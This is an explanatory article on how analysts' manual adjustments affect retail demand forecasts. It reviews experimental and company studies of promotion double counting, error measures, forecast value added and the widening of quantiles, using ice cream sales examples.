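Suppose the regression from earlier forecasts 227 tubs for next week, which already accounts for the 20% price cut and the display. The analyst sees only the total. The marketing calendar shows a promotion, and promotions usually double sales, so the analyst doubles the forecast and orders 454 tubs. If demand is 227, half the order is unsold at the end of the week.

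Someone who remembers that the tub normally sells 100 a week would notice the mistake, but an analyst responsible for thousands of products will not remember. The risk probably grows when a retailer replaces an old system with one that reads the promotion calendar. An adjustment that was necessary under the old system counts the promotion twice under the new one, and the analyst's screen may look the same.

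A baseline can also contain part of a promotion, as when a promoted week lifted the smoothed baseline from 100 tubs to 142. The right multiplier for next week's promotion is then 227/142, or 1.6. An analyst who applies the full uplift forecasts too much, and one who assumes the baseline already includes the whole promotion forecasts 85 tubs too few.

Several people can also act on the same news. If a promotions manager, an analyst and a senior manager each add 20% for one event, the forecast rises by 73%.

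Analysts can also count an effect twice when they adjust an average uplift. Suppose an analyst knows that promotions raise sales by 50% on average, and adds another 20% because a celebrity will appear in the advertisements. Some of the past promotions may also have used celebrities, in which case the 50% already includes part of the celebrity effect. Unless the analyst can check, they are guessing that none of those promotions used celebrities.

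### The average uplift and its distractions

In *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects*, Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal tested whether people stick to an average uplift when they also have less useful information. They asked management students in Britain and Turkey to play forecasters at a company that supplies supermarkets. For each of 12 products, the students saw 24 periods of sales, including one past promotion, and a baseline forecast. The researchers told them that the baseline excluded promotions and that promotions raised sales by 50% on average.

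The screen also showed up to four statements about the coming promotion, for example that its budget was double the usual amount or that focus groups had disliked the packs. Students could not know how much such details usually matter, and the details had no effect in the simulation. The sensible policy was to add about 50% every time.

Before starting, the students' median guess at a typical supermarket uplift was 50%. During the experiment, their median forecast was an uplift of 30%, and only a quarter of their adjustments exceeded 50%. (These figures cover 112 of the 126 participants. The researchers excluded those whose adjustments averaged below zero.)

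The students seemed to place their forecasts between the baseline and the sales in the last promotion. For example, if the baseline was 200 units and the last promotion had sold 300, an uplift of 30% meant a forecast of 260. According to the researchers' regression, forecasts were about 5% higher when the last promotion had sold 80% above the baseline instead of 50%, and about 11% higher with four encouraging statements instead of four discouraging ones. Even when encouraging and discouraging statements balanced, forecasts were worse than with no statements.

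A second experiment tested the two distractions separately on 30 executives taking a forecasting course. Some saw a past promotion and the rest saw statements, but none saw both. Both distractions affected the forecasts. The executives' median forecast uplift was 40%, but the mean was 49%, almost exactly the average they had been given. The two experiments are therefore stronger evidence that irrelevant details influence forecasts than that such details always lower them.

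Participants may have felt that entering 50% every time was too easy to be what the researchers wanted. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal accept this, but point out that forecasters in companies also make adjustments to show they are engaged. *Forecast value added in demand planning*, which uses company data, likewise reports that forecasters appeared to respond to irrelevant cues and finds only weak evidence that they made good use of information the algorithm lacked.

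### Copying the last promotion

The last promotion should have been given no weight in these experiments, because every product's promotions had the same average effect. Real products differ in that effect, so their past promotions can merit some weight. In the shrinkage example, which used invented but plausible figures, one past promotion of the ice cream got a weight of 0.2 against the category average. On the same logarithmic scale, the students gave the last promotion a weight of about 0.28, which would have been reasonable for the ice cream. The executives who saw a past promotion gave it 0.68, which would have been far too much.

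Relying on the last uplift is nevertheless the most common way to forecast promotions in practice, according to the same paper. Copying the last promotion's sales is riskier still. *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in which people chose the most similar past event and used its sales as their forecast, ignoring the baseline. Suppose the last ice cream promotion sold 240 tubs when normal sales were 100, and normal sales have since risen to 150. Copying the sales gives a forecast of 240 tubs, while copying the uplift, which was 2.4 times normal sales, gives 360.

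People in that experiment stopped matching past events when sales were very noisy, presumably because they could no longer pick out the promotion on the graph. The students in the later experiment also forecast slightly smaller uplifts for noisier products, although the average uplift was the same.

### Seeing patterns in noise

Analysts also adjust forecasts when no event is coming. The best forecast for a product with steady average sales is a flat line, even though its past sales go up and down. People tend to see patterns in these random movements and add similar movements to their forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal report that when a series has no trend, people's forecasts tend to fall between the long-run average and the latest figure.

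Reacting to random variation in sales makes forecasts less accurate even when it introduces no bias. If weekly sales vary randomly around 100 tubs with a standard deviation of 20, always forecasting 100 gives errors with that same standard deviation. An analyst who moves the forecast halfway towards the latest figure adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. This raises the standard deviation of the errors to √(20² + 10²), or 22.4, an increase of 12%.

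Analysts can nearly always find an explanation for a random movement. Fildes and Goodwin quote the explanation that customers had stocked up before an expected price increase, followed by another for why they had not done so before the previous year's increase. Either could be true, but being able to explain both outcomes afterwards gives an analyst no evidence for predicting the next one. In an experiment by Goodwin in 2000, participants made needless and damaging adjustments 85% of the time, and 35% of the time when they had to give a written reason.

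### After a large mistake

An analyst might be expected to grow more cautious after a bad adjustment. Petropoulos and colleagues looked for this in monthly forecasts for 774 pharmaceutical products between 2004 and 2006. Analysts had left only 2% of the forecasts unchanged, so the researchers had more than 18,000 adjustments to study. They compared each adjustment with the error it was supposed to correct:

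β = (adjusted forecast − statistical forecast) / (actual sales − statistical forecast).

A perfect adjustment has a β of 1. A β between 0 and 1 means the adjustment was in the right direction but too small, and a negative β means it was in the wrong direction. If an analyst raises a statistical forecast of 100 to 140 and sales turn out to be 110, β is the adjustment of 40 divided by the needed 10, or 4. The analyst was right that sales would exceed the forecast, but the adjustment increased the error from 10 units to 30.

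The adjusted forecast's error is |1 − β| times the statistical forecast's error. A quarter of all adjustments more than doubled the error, because β was below −1 or above 3. The researchers called such an adjustment a "big loss".

| | After a big loss | After any other adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Next adjustment is among the largest quarter | 30% | 23% |
| Next adjustment is also a big loss | 33% | 23% |
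| Effect of the largest adjustments on error | +33% | about 0% |

(The first two rows follow from the paper's counts. The last row compares adjusted with statistical forecasts.)

Analysts also tended to repeat their mistakes in the same direction. An analyst who had raised a forecast too far was more likely than usual to raise the next one too, even though the latest sales suggested lowering it.

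Petropoulos and colleagues considered several explanations and were left with the possibility that analysts had believed unreliable information and kept believing it after it failed. Running out of a medicine is worse than having some left over, but a steady safety margin would not explain why analysts lowered the statistical forecast in about 42% of their adjustments, or why they occasionally made huge changes. The months before big losses were not exceptional, which counts against the idea that analysts expected an exceptional month to balance out in the next one. The statistical forecast also did not miss badly in the month after two big losses, as it would have done if analysts had expected a real event too early and it had then arrived.

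Part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. An adjustment can double the error most easily when the statistical forecast was already accurate. If a product is easy to forecast and its analyst habitually makes large changes, one big loss will follow another even if the analyst isn't reacting to the previous one. The table pools all products, so its counts cannot separate such habits from reactions to the last mistake. Either way, a retailer has reason to check the next adjustment after a big loss closely.

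### Low in the laboratory, high in companies

The students' forecasts for promotions were too low, but several studies of company records find that adjusted forecasts tend to be too high, though at least one found the opposite. These findings are not directly comparable because the company studies cover all periods, not only promotions. There are also reasons to expect them to differ.

In the experiment, the baseline excluded the effect of promotions, and participants knew this. Those who adjusted it too little made forecasts that were too low. In a company, the baseline may already include part of the promotion's effect, so even a modest adjustment can make the forecast too high.

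Company forecasters also have more to gain from a particular forecast than students in an experiment do. Fildes, Goodwin and Önkal promised some students a chance of a shopping voucher if promotions did well, and others a voucher for accuracy, but neither offer had a significant effect on the forecasts. A voucher doesn't reproduce the pressure from a sales director who wants the annual target met. In *Human judgment*, Kolassa and colleagues describe forecasters who keep forecasts close to financial targets, and junior managers who raise them because their superiors punish bad news. Sales staff may also inflate a forecast to make sure they get enough stock.

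In the survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 64% of respondents who thought one direction of error was worse said that forecasting too low was worse than forecasting too high. A high service target, such as keeping a product in stock 95% of the time, may also raise forecasts.

Some incentives push forecasts down rather than up. Salespeople whose bonus depends on beating the forecast have a reason to keep it low, and an operations manager may lower it to hide a lack of capacity. To correct for incentives, a retailer therefore needs to know who made each change and what that person stood to gain. It cannot just take the same percentage off every forecast.

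### Errors from a system called AI

Analysts react to mistakes made by forecasting software, and more strongly if they know the software is AI, though they may be slow to learn from their own mistakes. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and a field study with about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI-based system.

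In the laboratory, calling the system AI did not by itself make a significant difference to participants' adjustments. But participants reacted more strongly to poor forecasts if they came from AI. The retailer's staff did the same, and they also made larger adjustments to the AI system's forecasts overall. In both settings, users made smaller adjustments as the system's performance improved.

McKinley and colleagues think people expect more from AI and are more disappointed when it fails. The experiments support this better than the field study, because the retailer changed the system as well as its name. Its staff may have made larger adjustments simply because they did not know the new system yet.

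Analysts are right to correct a system that is always 10% too high, but they risk treating ordinary random misses as signs of failure too. If an analyst looks after 500 products and every 90% quantile forecast is perfectly calibrated, demand will still exceed the forecast for about 50 products on an average day. An analyst who expects AI to avoid such misses will see each one as a reason to intervene.

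### True information that cannot improve a forecast

An analyst can enter correct information properly, ignore irrelevant information and still make the forecast worse. Kerkkänen and Huiskonen (2014), in *The role of contextual information in demand forecasting*, found this problem at a large manufacturer whose salespeople forecast each customer's orders month by month. The salespeople often knew that an order was coming but forecast it for the wrong month. Their forecasts beat statistical ones for some customers, but the two were about equally accurate when added up across customers.

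Suppose the supermarket knows that the school will buy an extra 90 tubs in one of the next three weeks, with each week equally likely. If the analyst ignores the order, the total absolute error is 90 tubs. If the analyst adds 30 tubs to each week, the forecast is 60 too low in the week of the order and 30 too high in each of the other two, for a total of 120.

In general, let the order be x units and let it arrive in one of n weeks. If the analyst adds a units to each week, with a between 0 and x, the total absolute error is

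x + a(n − 2).

The information reduces the error only if the analyst knows the exact week. With two possible weeks, the adjustment makes no difference, and with three or more, every unit added increases the error.

This result depends on the error measure. Forecasting the median minimises expected absolute error, and in any given week the school most likely buys nothing extra. Spreading the order out does better on squared error, with a total of 5,400 against 8,100, and gets the three-week sales total exactly right. Ice cream keeps, so the store could order 90 extra tubs before the first week. The analyst's information is therefore valuable for planning, but a manager who scores weekly forecasts by MAE would see the adjustment as a mistake.

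If a change will be lasting but its timing is uncertain, however, Kerkkänen and Huiskonen show that the best policy is to assume it will happen in the middle of the period. Suppose a rival shop will close for good at the start of one of the next four weeks, and the supermarket will then sell 20 more tubs a week. If the analyst ignores the closure, the total error over the four weeks averages 50 tubs. Adding 20 tubs a week from the third week onwards cuts the average error to 20.

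The same calculation applies when the event is uncertain. If a store has a 40% chance of an extra order for 30 tubs, ignoring it gives an average absolute error of 12 tubs, and adding the full 30 gives 18. For a single customer or store, an adjustment reduces the average error only if the event is more likely than not. But if two stores each have an independent 40% chance of such an order, adding 30 tubs to their combined forecast cuts its average error from 24 to 15.6. An analyst who hears about both possible orders should therefore leave each store's forecast alone but raise the forecast for the warehouse that supplies them.

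## Are forecasts more accurate after analysts adjust them?

Adjustments improve forecasts for only a little over half of products. Analysts usually help when they lower a forecast, especially by a lot, and more often do harm when they raise one. But much of this evidence comes from companies where analysts knew about promotions and the forecasting systems had no data on them. Two studies gave the model promotion data as well. At a household goods manufacturer, the model was more accurate than the analysts on average, although the analysts still had useful information. At a supplier to a Chinese online retailer, analysts halved the error for some products and more than doubled it for others.

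The broadest study is *Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025), in which Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets applied the same analysis to public data on about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. Adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for just over half of SKUs, but results varied between datasets. In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (2024), Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov quote ranges from a 2023 version of the study: 37.5% to 77.5% for improvements in bias, and 16.5% to 84.4% for improvements in forecast value added. These are apparently percentages of SKUs.

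A success rate of about half is better than random guessing would achieve. Suppose monthly demand varies around an unbiased forecast of 100 units with a standard deviation of 20, and an analyst moves the forecast up or down by 10 units at random. An upward move helps only if demand exceeds 105, which happens 40% of the time. Over 24 months, random moves like these would reduce the MAE for only about one product in seven. Analysts who improve the forecasts for half of their products must therefore have useful information or be correcting a biased baseline. The same applies to individual forecasts. In Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2023), *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning*, an article on six datasets, about half of the adjusted forecasts were more accurate than the originals.

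If analysts have useful private information, their adjustments should predict the system's error well, because they will raise the forecast when it would otherwise have been too low, and by roughly the right amount. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found only weak evidence of this. Like the participants in the experiments, analysts seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2024), a talk about the research, gives a large error in the previous forecast as one reason for adjusting. However, forecast databases seldom record what an analyst had heard, so the researchers may have missed some good use of private information.

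### Four companies and 12,500 adjustments

The best-known earlier study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), covers the four British-based companies from the previous section: a national retailer and manufacturers of medicines, food and cleaning products. It found that adjustments increased average accuracy in three of the four. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often reduced it.

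Most of the study's more than 60,000 forecasts were not adjusted, so they provide no evidence about adjustments. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), a working paper on the same data, lists 66,068 forecasts. The retailer made 84% of them, and its staff adjusted only about one in ten of its forecasts. Analysts adjusted only about 12,500 forecasts in all, roughly 7,000 of them at the three manufacturers.

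Adjustments cut the MAPE at the manufacturers by an average of 3.6 percentage points. But more than a third of the upward adjustments raised a forecast that was already too high. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the MAPE would have fallen by over 20 points if the companies had allowed only downward adjustments. They also checked whether analysts had simply expected promotions to take effect too soon, but found no evidence that they had.

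The figures from the only retailer among the four companies cannot show how well its staff predicted demand. Fildes and Goodwin found that the staff were often estimating how much stock to hold, although they called the result a forecast. Their upward adjustments raised the MAPE from 32% to 65%, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. Either error always leaves the forecast above demand, so someone who wants enough stock for five weeks out of six will appear to fail 83% of the time.

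Analysts may have done better with downward adjustments because they are less prone to optimism when they expect bad news. Another possible explanation is that a low forecast can limit stock, and therefore the sales used to judge the forecast. Suppose the system forecasts sales of 100 tubs of ice cream, the analyst cuts the forecast to 60, and the store stocks 70. If 90 customers want a tub, the store records 70 sales. The analyst's change reduced the error from 30 tubs to 10 when measured against sales, but increased it from 10 to 30 when measured against demand. A forecast that is too high seldom raises sales enough to look accurate, because extra stock brings in few extra customers.

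Studies of other companies also show mixed results. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (Feddersen, 2024) reviews a series of papers by Mathews and Diamantopoulos on a British healthcare company. Its managers were good at picking out the system's inaccurate forecasts, and their changes improved accuracy overall but made the forecasts too optimistic. Franses and Legerstee found that analysts at a pharmaceutical company adjusted about 90% of forecasts. The analysts are unlikely to have had exceptional news about that many, so many of the changes probably had little to do with private information.

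### How the error measure changes the verdict

Upward adjustments have a poor record partly because of how researchers score them. The MAPE gives errors the most weight when demand turns out low, which is also when an upward adjustment is most likely to have been a mistake.

Suppose the system forecasts 100 units for each of two weeks, and the analyst raises both forecasts to 150. Demand is 200 in the first week and 110 in the second.

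| | Demand | System's error | Analyst's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 200 | 100 (50%) | 50 (25%) |
| Second week | 110 | 10 (9%) | 40 (36%) |
| Average | | 55 (29.5%) | 45 (30.7%) |

The analyst has reduced the average error by 10 units, or 18%, but the MAPE has gone up slightly.

*Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) found the same thing in real data from a consumer goods distributor, covering 3,012 monthly forecasts for 254 products. The table shows three measures of how the adjustments changed the error.

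| Measure | Upward adjustments | Downward adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 26.0% → 26.1% | 34.3% → 20.7% |
| Median percentage error | 20.1% → 17.0% | 16.9% → 15.0% |
| Typical change in a product's MAE | −12% | −20% |

Upward adjustments did not improve accuracy as measured by the MAPE, but they did by the other two measures. Downward adjustments reduced the MAE by more than upward ones did.

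The last row uses the measure that Davydenko and colleagues recommend. They divide each product's MAE after adjustment by its MAE before adjustment, then average the logarithms of these ratios, giving more weight to products with more forecasts. An ordinary average of the ratios would be biased against the analyst. If adjustments halve the error for one product and double it for another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their ordinary average of 1.25 suggests that adjusting raised errors by 25%. The average of their logarithms is zero, because the halving and doubling cancel out. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) concludes that many common error measures are unsuited to judging adjustments to SKU-level forecasts.

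These forecasts probably come from one of the four companies in the earlier study. They cover the same period as the cleaning products manufacturer's forecasts, March 2004 to December 2005, and a similar number of products, so they should not count as evidence from a fifth company. They also cast doubt on the claim that banning upward adjustments would have cut the manufacturers' MAPE by over 20 points, because much of that reduction might have disappeared under a fairer error measure.

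### Analysts who knew about promotions and systems that did not

The four companies' systems forecast from past sales alone, using simple methods that were mostly variants of exponential smoothing. The analysts then met colleagues from marketing, sales and production to discuss promotion plans, weather forecasts, stock and customers. An improvement in accuracy after such a meeting therefore reflects both the promotion calendar and the analysts' judgement.

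The ice cream promotion from earlier shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. The baseline was 100 tubs and the regression forecast was 227. Suppose the analyst forecasts 250 and the store sells 240. The analyst's error is 10 tubs, compared with 140 for the baseline and 13 for the regression. For a retailer that already has the regression, the analyst's work would reduce the error by only 3 tubs.

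The same problem affects downward adjustments. When a past promotion has inflated a simple system's baseline, an analyst who brings the forecast back down will make it more accurate, but a model with the promotion calendar would not have made the mistake. Some of the good record of downward adjustments may therefore come from correcting errors that a better system would avoid.

Forecasters may still make bad adjustments when they have better software. In a study by Sroginis, Fildes and Kourentzes, described by Fahimnia and colleagues, forecasters working with promotion models often misread the information and adjusted too much. *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations*, by De Baets and Harvey, reports more encouraging results from the laboratory. Participants' forecasts were too low during promotions and too high in normal periods. Simple statistical forecasts made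 their answers less scattered but did not remove these biases. In a second experiment, participants received optimal statistical forecasts that fully included promotions. According to Fahimnia and colleagues, this almost eliminated the biases and reduced random error by 20%. So people forecast better with a good model's help, but this doesn't show whether they forecast better than the model alone.

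### A promotion model at a household goods manufacturer

Trapero, Pedregal and colleagues (2012), in *Analysis of judgmental adjustments in the presence of promotions*, compared analysts' forecasts with those of a model that used the dates of upcoming promotions. They used weekly data from October 2008 to July 2011 on 169 products from a household goods manufacturer. After removing zero values, they had 18,096 forecasts, 8% of them for promotion weeks. The company's system used exponential smoothing without promotion data, and analysts raised 59% of its forecasts and lowered 23%.

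The researchers added a promotion effect to exponential smoothing. The model's only extra input was an indicator equal to 1 in promotion weeks and 0 otherwise, but the effect could build up or fade over several weeks. They re-estimated the model every week with the data available at that point and forecast one week ahead, as the company did. For a product's first promotion, they had no earlier promotion data, so they could estimate the effect only as the promotion went on.

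The table gives the MAE in the test data, after dividing each product's errors by the standard deviation of its sales.

| | Company's system | Analysts | Promotion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion weeks | 0.956 | 1.119 | 0.886 |
| Other weeks | 0.786 | 0.797 | 0.787 |
| All weeks | 0.819 | 0.858 | 0.805 |

In promotion weeks, the analysts' error (MAPE) was 17% higher than that of a system that had no information about the promotions. The promotion model's error was 7% lower than the system's and 21% lower than the analysts'. On the logarithmic measure that Davydenko and colleagues recommend, adjustments also made promotion forecasts worse, by 14%, and the model made them 7% better.

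A small number of very large increases caused most of the loss in accuracy. In a typical promotion week, the system's forecast was 32% below the quantity the company shipped, while the analysts' was 17% above it. The analysts were therefore right to raise the system's forecasts. In promotion weeks, increases of up to about three standard deviations of a product's sales generally improved the forecast, and most increases were in this range. Larger increases made the forecast worse, and some reached almost ten standard deviations.

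This qualifies the finding from the four companies that larger adjustments help more. An analyst may need good evidence to make a fairly large change, as Fildes and Goodwin suggest, but an extremely large increase probably comes more from enthusiasm about the promotion than from evidence.

The comparison favoured the analysts in one respect. The model included only whether a promotion was on, while the analysts could ask their colleagues about the discount or the advertising. Lancaster University's *New research insights on how to best Forecast for Promotions* (2012) describes a fuller model that can handle several types of promotion at once and uses their effects on established products to forecast for new ones. It reports that such models improve accuracy by around 30%.

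Trapero and colleagues then tested whether the analysts' forecasts contained any information that the promotion model had missed. They regressed actual shipments on both forecasts, with weights that had to add up to 1. If the model captured everything the analysts knew, the weight on the analysts' forecast would be zero. The estimated weight was significantly different from zero (p < 0.01).

A forecast can be less accurate than another and still help to improve it. Suppose the model forecasts 220 units, the analysts forecast 300, and the company ships 245. The analysts' error is more than twice the model's, but a weighted average that gives their forecast a quarter of the weight is 240, which is closer than either forecast alone.

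The researchers built a hybrid forecast along these lines. It gave the analysts one weight when they made a moderate increase (up to 2.5 standard deviations) and another weight otherwise. They estimated the weights on 60% of the promotion data and tested them on the rest, where the hybrid had the lowest error of all the methods, including an even split between model and managers. The hybrid also corrects for average bias, so some of its gain may not come from the analysts' information. The researchers also point out that analysts might adjust differently if they knew a formula would change their forecasts afterwards.

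### A randomised trial with 1,888 products

At the manufacturer, analysts chose which forecasts to change. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023) instead randomly assigned how far analysts could intervene, in a field experiment reported in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*. They worked with a multinational consumer goods supplier forecasting orders from one of China's largest online retailers. The supplier's system combined a neural network with a standard time-series method. Its inputs included past demand, scheduled promotions and the retailer's indications of demand for the next 13 weeks, so it had much more information than the systems in the earlier studies.

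The researchers assigned each of 1,888 products to one of three groups and kept it there for 50 weeks:

- for 873 products, the system forecast alone;
- for 746, analysts could intervene in two of the six steps of the forecasting process, which set the retailer's share of demand and the balance between the supplier's forecast and the retailer's;
- for 269, analysts could intervene in all six steps.

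The last group was smaller because it required more work from the 15 analysts. They did not know about the experimental groups and could still use information that the system lacked, such as a change in marketing strategy or production.

Revilla and colleagues counted products launched in the previous six months as highly uncertain and all others as less uncertain. The table shows the average error as a percentage of actual demand, after statistical adjustments for price, turnover, segment and category.

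| Products and horizon | System alone | Analysts in two steps | Analysts in all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 159% | 135% | 78% |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 50% | 31% | 55% |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 105% | 92% | 223% |
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 81% | 100% | 199% |

Analysts helped most with forecasts made 13 weeks ahead for established products, which had plenty of sales history. Full intervention, in all six steps, cut the error of these forecasts by 51%. Analysts did worst with new products two weeks ahead, where full intervention raised the error by 147%. For established products two weeks ahead, intervening in two steps cut the error by 39%, but full intervention made no significant difference compared with the system alone.

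Revilla and colleagues suggest that experienced analysts recognise unusual changes in demand for a familiar product, but mistake random variation for a real change when a product has little history or the forecast horizon is short. This fits the tendency to see patterns in random movements, but the experiment measured only the analysts' forecasts, not their reasoning.

The gain for established products was large partly because the system's forecasts were poor and left the analysts a lot to correct. Its 13-week forecasts for these products had an average percentage error of 159%. By this measure they were worse than forecasting no sales at all, which always gives an error of 100%. Oddly, the system did worse at this horizon on established products than on new ones, which were supposed to be harder to predict.

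The description of the 13-week measure is also unclear, because at one point it refers to forecast demand divided by actual demand. If the figures are ratios of this kind, the best value is 100%, not zero. Full intervention would still be more accurate than the system alone for established products (22% too low against 59% too high) and less accurate for new ones (123% too high against 5%).

Although the trial lasted 50 weeks, the researchers analysed only the last week, in April 2020, during the Covid pandemic. Products sold in the same week through the same retailer are exposed to many of the same shocks, so 1,888 products provide less evidence than 1,888 independent tests. New products made up 27% of the total, so if the groups were balanced, the results for full intervention on new products come from only about 70 products. Random assignment makes this the stronger design for measuring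 how analysts affect a forecast, but the exact percentages may not apply to other weeks or companies.

### What analysts know and what companies gain from it

The best argument for keeping analysts involved is that they often know something a model has missed, even when their own forecasts are no more accurate. The hybrid at the household goods manufacturer is one example. Feddersen describes another, a 1990 study of five companies in which Blattberg and Hoch found that managers and models were about equally accurate, but the managers' forecasts explained an average of 25% of the variance that the models did not. Using that information fully would reduce the typical error by about 13%.

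This knowledge seems to be specific to particular products. In a 1988 study by Edmundson and colleagues, practitioners who knew the products forecast significantly better, while general knowledge of the industry did not help. Sanders and Ritzman found in 1992 that experienced warehouse planners beat a statistical method on products with highly variable sales but only matched it on stable ones. Sales of an established product may vary because of events that planners hear about. Analysts in the Chinese trial did badly under high uncertainty, but there the uncertainty was about newly launched products, which nobody had much experience of.

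The case for leaving forecasts alone is that companies seldom benefit from this knowledge. They use the analysts' adjusted forecast as it stands, and at the household goods manufacturer it was less accurate than the unadjusted one. This is partly because people find it hard to judge how useful a piece of information is. Feddersen cites an experiment by Goodwin and colleagues in which participants kept acting on rumours that were right only 62.5% of the time and gave no indication of the size of the change. Adjusting forecasts also takes time. The pharmaceutical company among the four British-based companies held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

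The value of analysts' knowledge also depends on what information the model already has. In the survey described earlier, respondents most often named promotions as an important reason for using judgement, but the evidence from the household goods manufacturer suggests that even a crude promotion indicator in the model accounts for them better on average. Once the model has the promotion calendar, analysts can contribute most on events it has no record of, such as a road closure or a customer's one-off order. Those events are rare for any one product, so they justify far fewer adjustments than most of these companies made.

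### What a fair test needs

A fair test of analysts' adjustments gives the model all the information that the company could reasonably have put in a database, including the promotion calendar as it stood when the forecast was made. Otherwise, an adjustment may improve the forecast only because the analyst had the calendar and the model didn't. Some information is known only to the analyst and can't be given to the model, but analysts can record their reason for each change before the outcome is known. The retailer can then check whether changes made for a particular reason, such as local events, improve forecasts.

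A fair comparison also requires the model and the analyst to have the same forecast origin. Suppose the system forecasts on Sunday evening that a store will sell 100 tubs in the coming week. By Wednesday evening the store has sold 60, when it would normally have sold 43. If an analyst then raises the weekly forecast to 120 and the total is 118, the analyst will look perceptive. But adding normal sales for the remaining four days to the 60 already sold gives 117, which is slightly closer. However, Fahimnia and colleagues cite a study in which changes made closer to the time of sale, when more information was available, were larger and more often upward, but not consistently more accurate.

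Forecast value added (FVA) analysis requires retailers to save the untouched forecast and each later version. If they also save two baseline forecasts, one with event data and one without, they can tell how much accuracy comes from the event data and how much from the analyst's adjustments.

*A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024) argues that even with good records, FVA cannot distinguish insight from luck. If a marketing manager raises the forecast because of a new slogan and sales go up, the slogan may have had nothing to do with it. This is a fair objection to judging a single adjustment, but luck is a poor explanation for a high success rate over many adjustments. In the example at the start of this section, random moves of 10 units improved an unbiased forecast 40% of the time. An analyst who improved 60 of 100 unrelated forecasts would be about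 four standard deviations above that rate.

A biased baseline is a more serious problem, because it can make an analyst with no insight look good. If the system's forecasts are always 10% too low, anyone who routinely adds 10% will have a positive FVA. The retailer can check for this by correcting the baseline for its average past error before comparing the analyst's forecasts with it.

Doherty also argues that companies should automate forecasting, citing the M5 competition, in which machine-learning methods took all of the top 50 places. But the entrants worked from the same historical data, and Walmart's own analysts, who have private information, did not compete, so the results cannot show how much that information improves forecasts.

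Finally, a retailer can test adjustments by letting analysts enter them as usual but having the ordering system ignore a random half. This shows whether lower forecasts only look accurate because they lead to less stock and so fewer sales, which comparing two saved forecasts cannot reveal. The test has to cover several promotions and holidays, and the retailer has to compare both forecasts with demand, not just recorded sales.

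## What do manual adjustments do to the stated uncertainty?

An event adds uncertainty as well as sales. If an analyst raises only the central forecast, the range around it is too narrow, and the store runs out more often than planned. Ranges that people state themselves also tend to be too narrow. A high target for product availability pushes people's central forecasts up, which partly hides the fact that the range is too narrow. The company studies of adjustments described so far scored central forecasts, so they provide no direct evidence on what happened to the quantiles.

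### Why an order needs a quantile

Suppose weekly demand for the one-litre tub follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the store stocks 100 tubs, it runs out in half of all weeks. How many more it should stock depends on costs. Say a missed sale loses £1.90 of profit and a leftover tub costs 10p to keep. One more tub is worth stocking as long as £1.90 times the chance of selling it exceeds 10p times the chance of not selling it. The two are equal when the chance of selling it is 5%, so the store should stock the 95% quantile, which is 100 + 1.645 × 20, or 133 tubs. In general, the best level is

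q = cost of a missing unit / (cost of a missing unit + cost of a leftover unit).

Iyer and Dabbeeru simulated store orders in which a missing unit cost four times as much as a leftover one, so they ordered the 80% quantile of forecast demand.

The best service level may change during a promotion. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, points out that little annoys customers as much as a missing promoted item, but that leftover promotional stock can clog the shelves for a long time, so a retailer may want a lower level than usual. The retailer needs the right spread of demand to work out the quantile for any level, and Kolassa notes that promotions change that spread too.

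### Moving the average and leaving the spread

Now suppose the analyst learns that the school next door is holding its fair next week. Past fairs have added 50 tubs on average, with a standard deviation of 30. The analyst raises the forecast from 100 to 150. If the fair's effect is unrelated to the ordinary variation in sales, the variances add up:

standard deviation = √(20² + 30²) ≈ 36.

The 95% quantile is then 150 + 1.645 × 36, or about 209 tubs. If the software shifts the whole forecast up by 50 but leaves the standard deviation at 20, it puts the quantile at 183. That is only 0.91 of the correct standard deviation above the mean, so demand stays below it only 82% of the time. The store will run out in more than one such week in six, instead of the one in 20 it planned for.

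The result depends on what the software does with the quantile when someone changes the forecast.

| Treatment of the 95% quantile | Quantile | Share of fair weeks covered |
|---|---|---|
| Left where it was | 133 | 32% |
| Moved up by 50 tubs | 183 | 82% |
| Multiplied by 1.5, like the forecast | 199 | 91% |
| Recalculated with the fair's own spread | 209 | 95% |

Multiplying works fairly well here because it widens the spread to 30, but an event's uncertainty does not necessarily grow in proportion to its sales. The linear method for giving TimesFM a promotion calendar can make the same mistake as the analyst.

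Even 209 may be too low. Hot weather increases both attendance at the fair and ice cream sales on other days, so the two sources of error may be correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the quantile rises to 217. The figure of 30 also has to include the analyst's error in estimating the average effect, which is large if the estimate comes from two or three fairs.

However, the system's original spread may already include some of the uncertainty about events. Suppose one week in five has a fair, but the system has no data on which weeks those are. It forecasts average sales of 110 tubs with a standard deviation of 31, which reflects past errors from both kinds of week. An analyst who adds 40 tubs for a fair and leaves the spread unchanged gets a quantile of about 202, which covers 92% of fair weeks. The unadjusted forecast leads to overstocking in ordinary weeks, so an analyst who knows that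 no fair is coming should lower both the forecast and the spread. A retailer therefore has to know which weeks the system's errors came from before deciding how much to widen a range.

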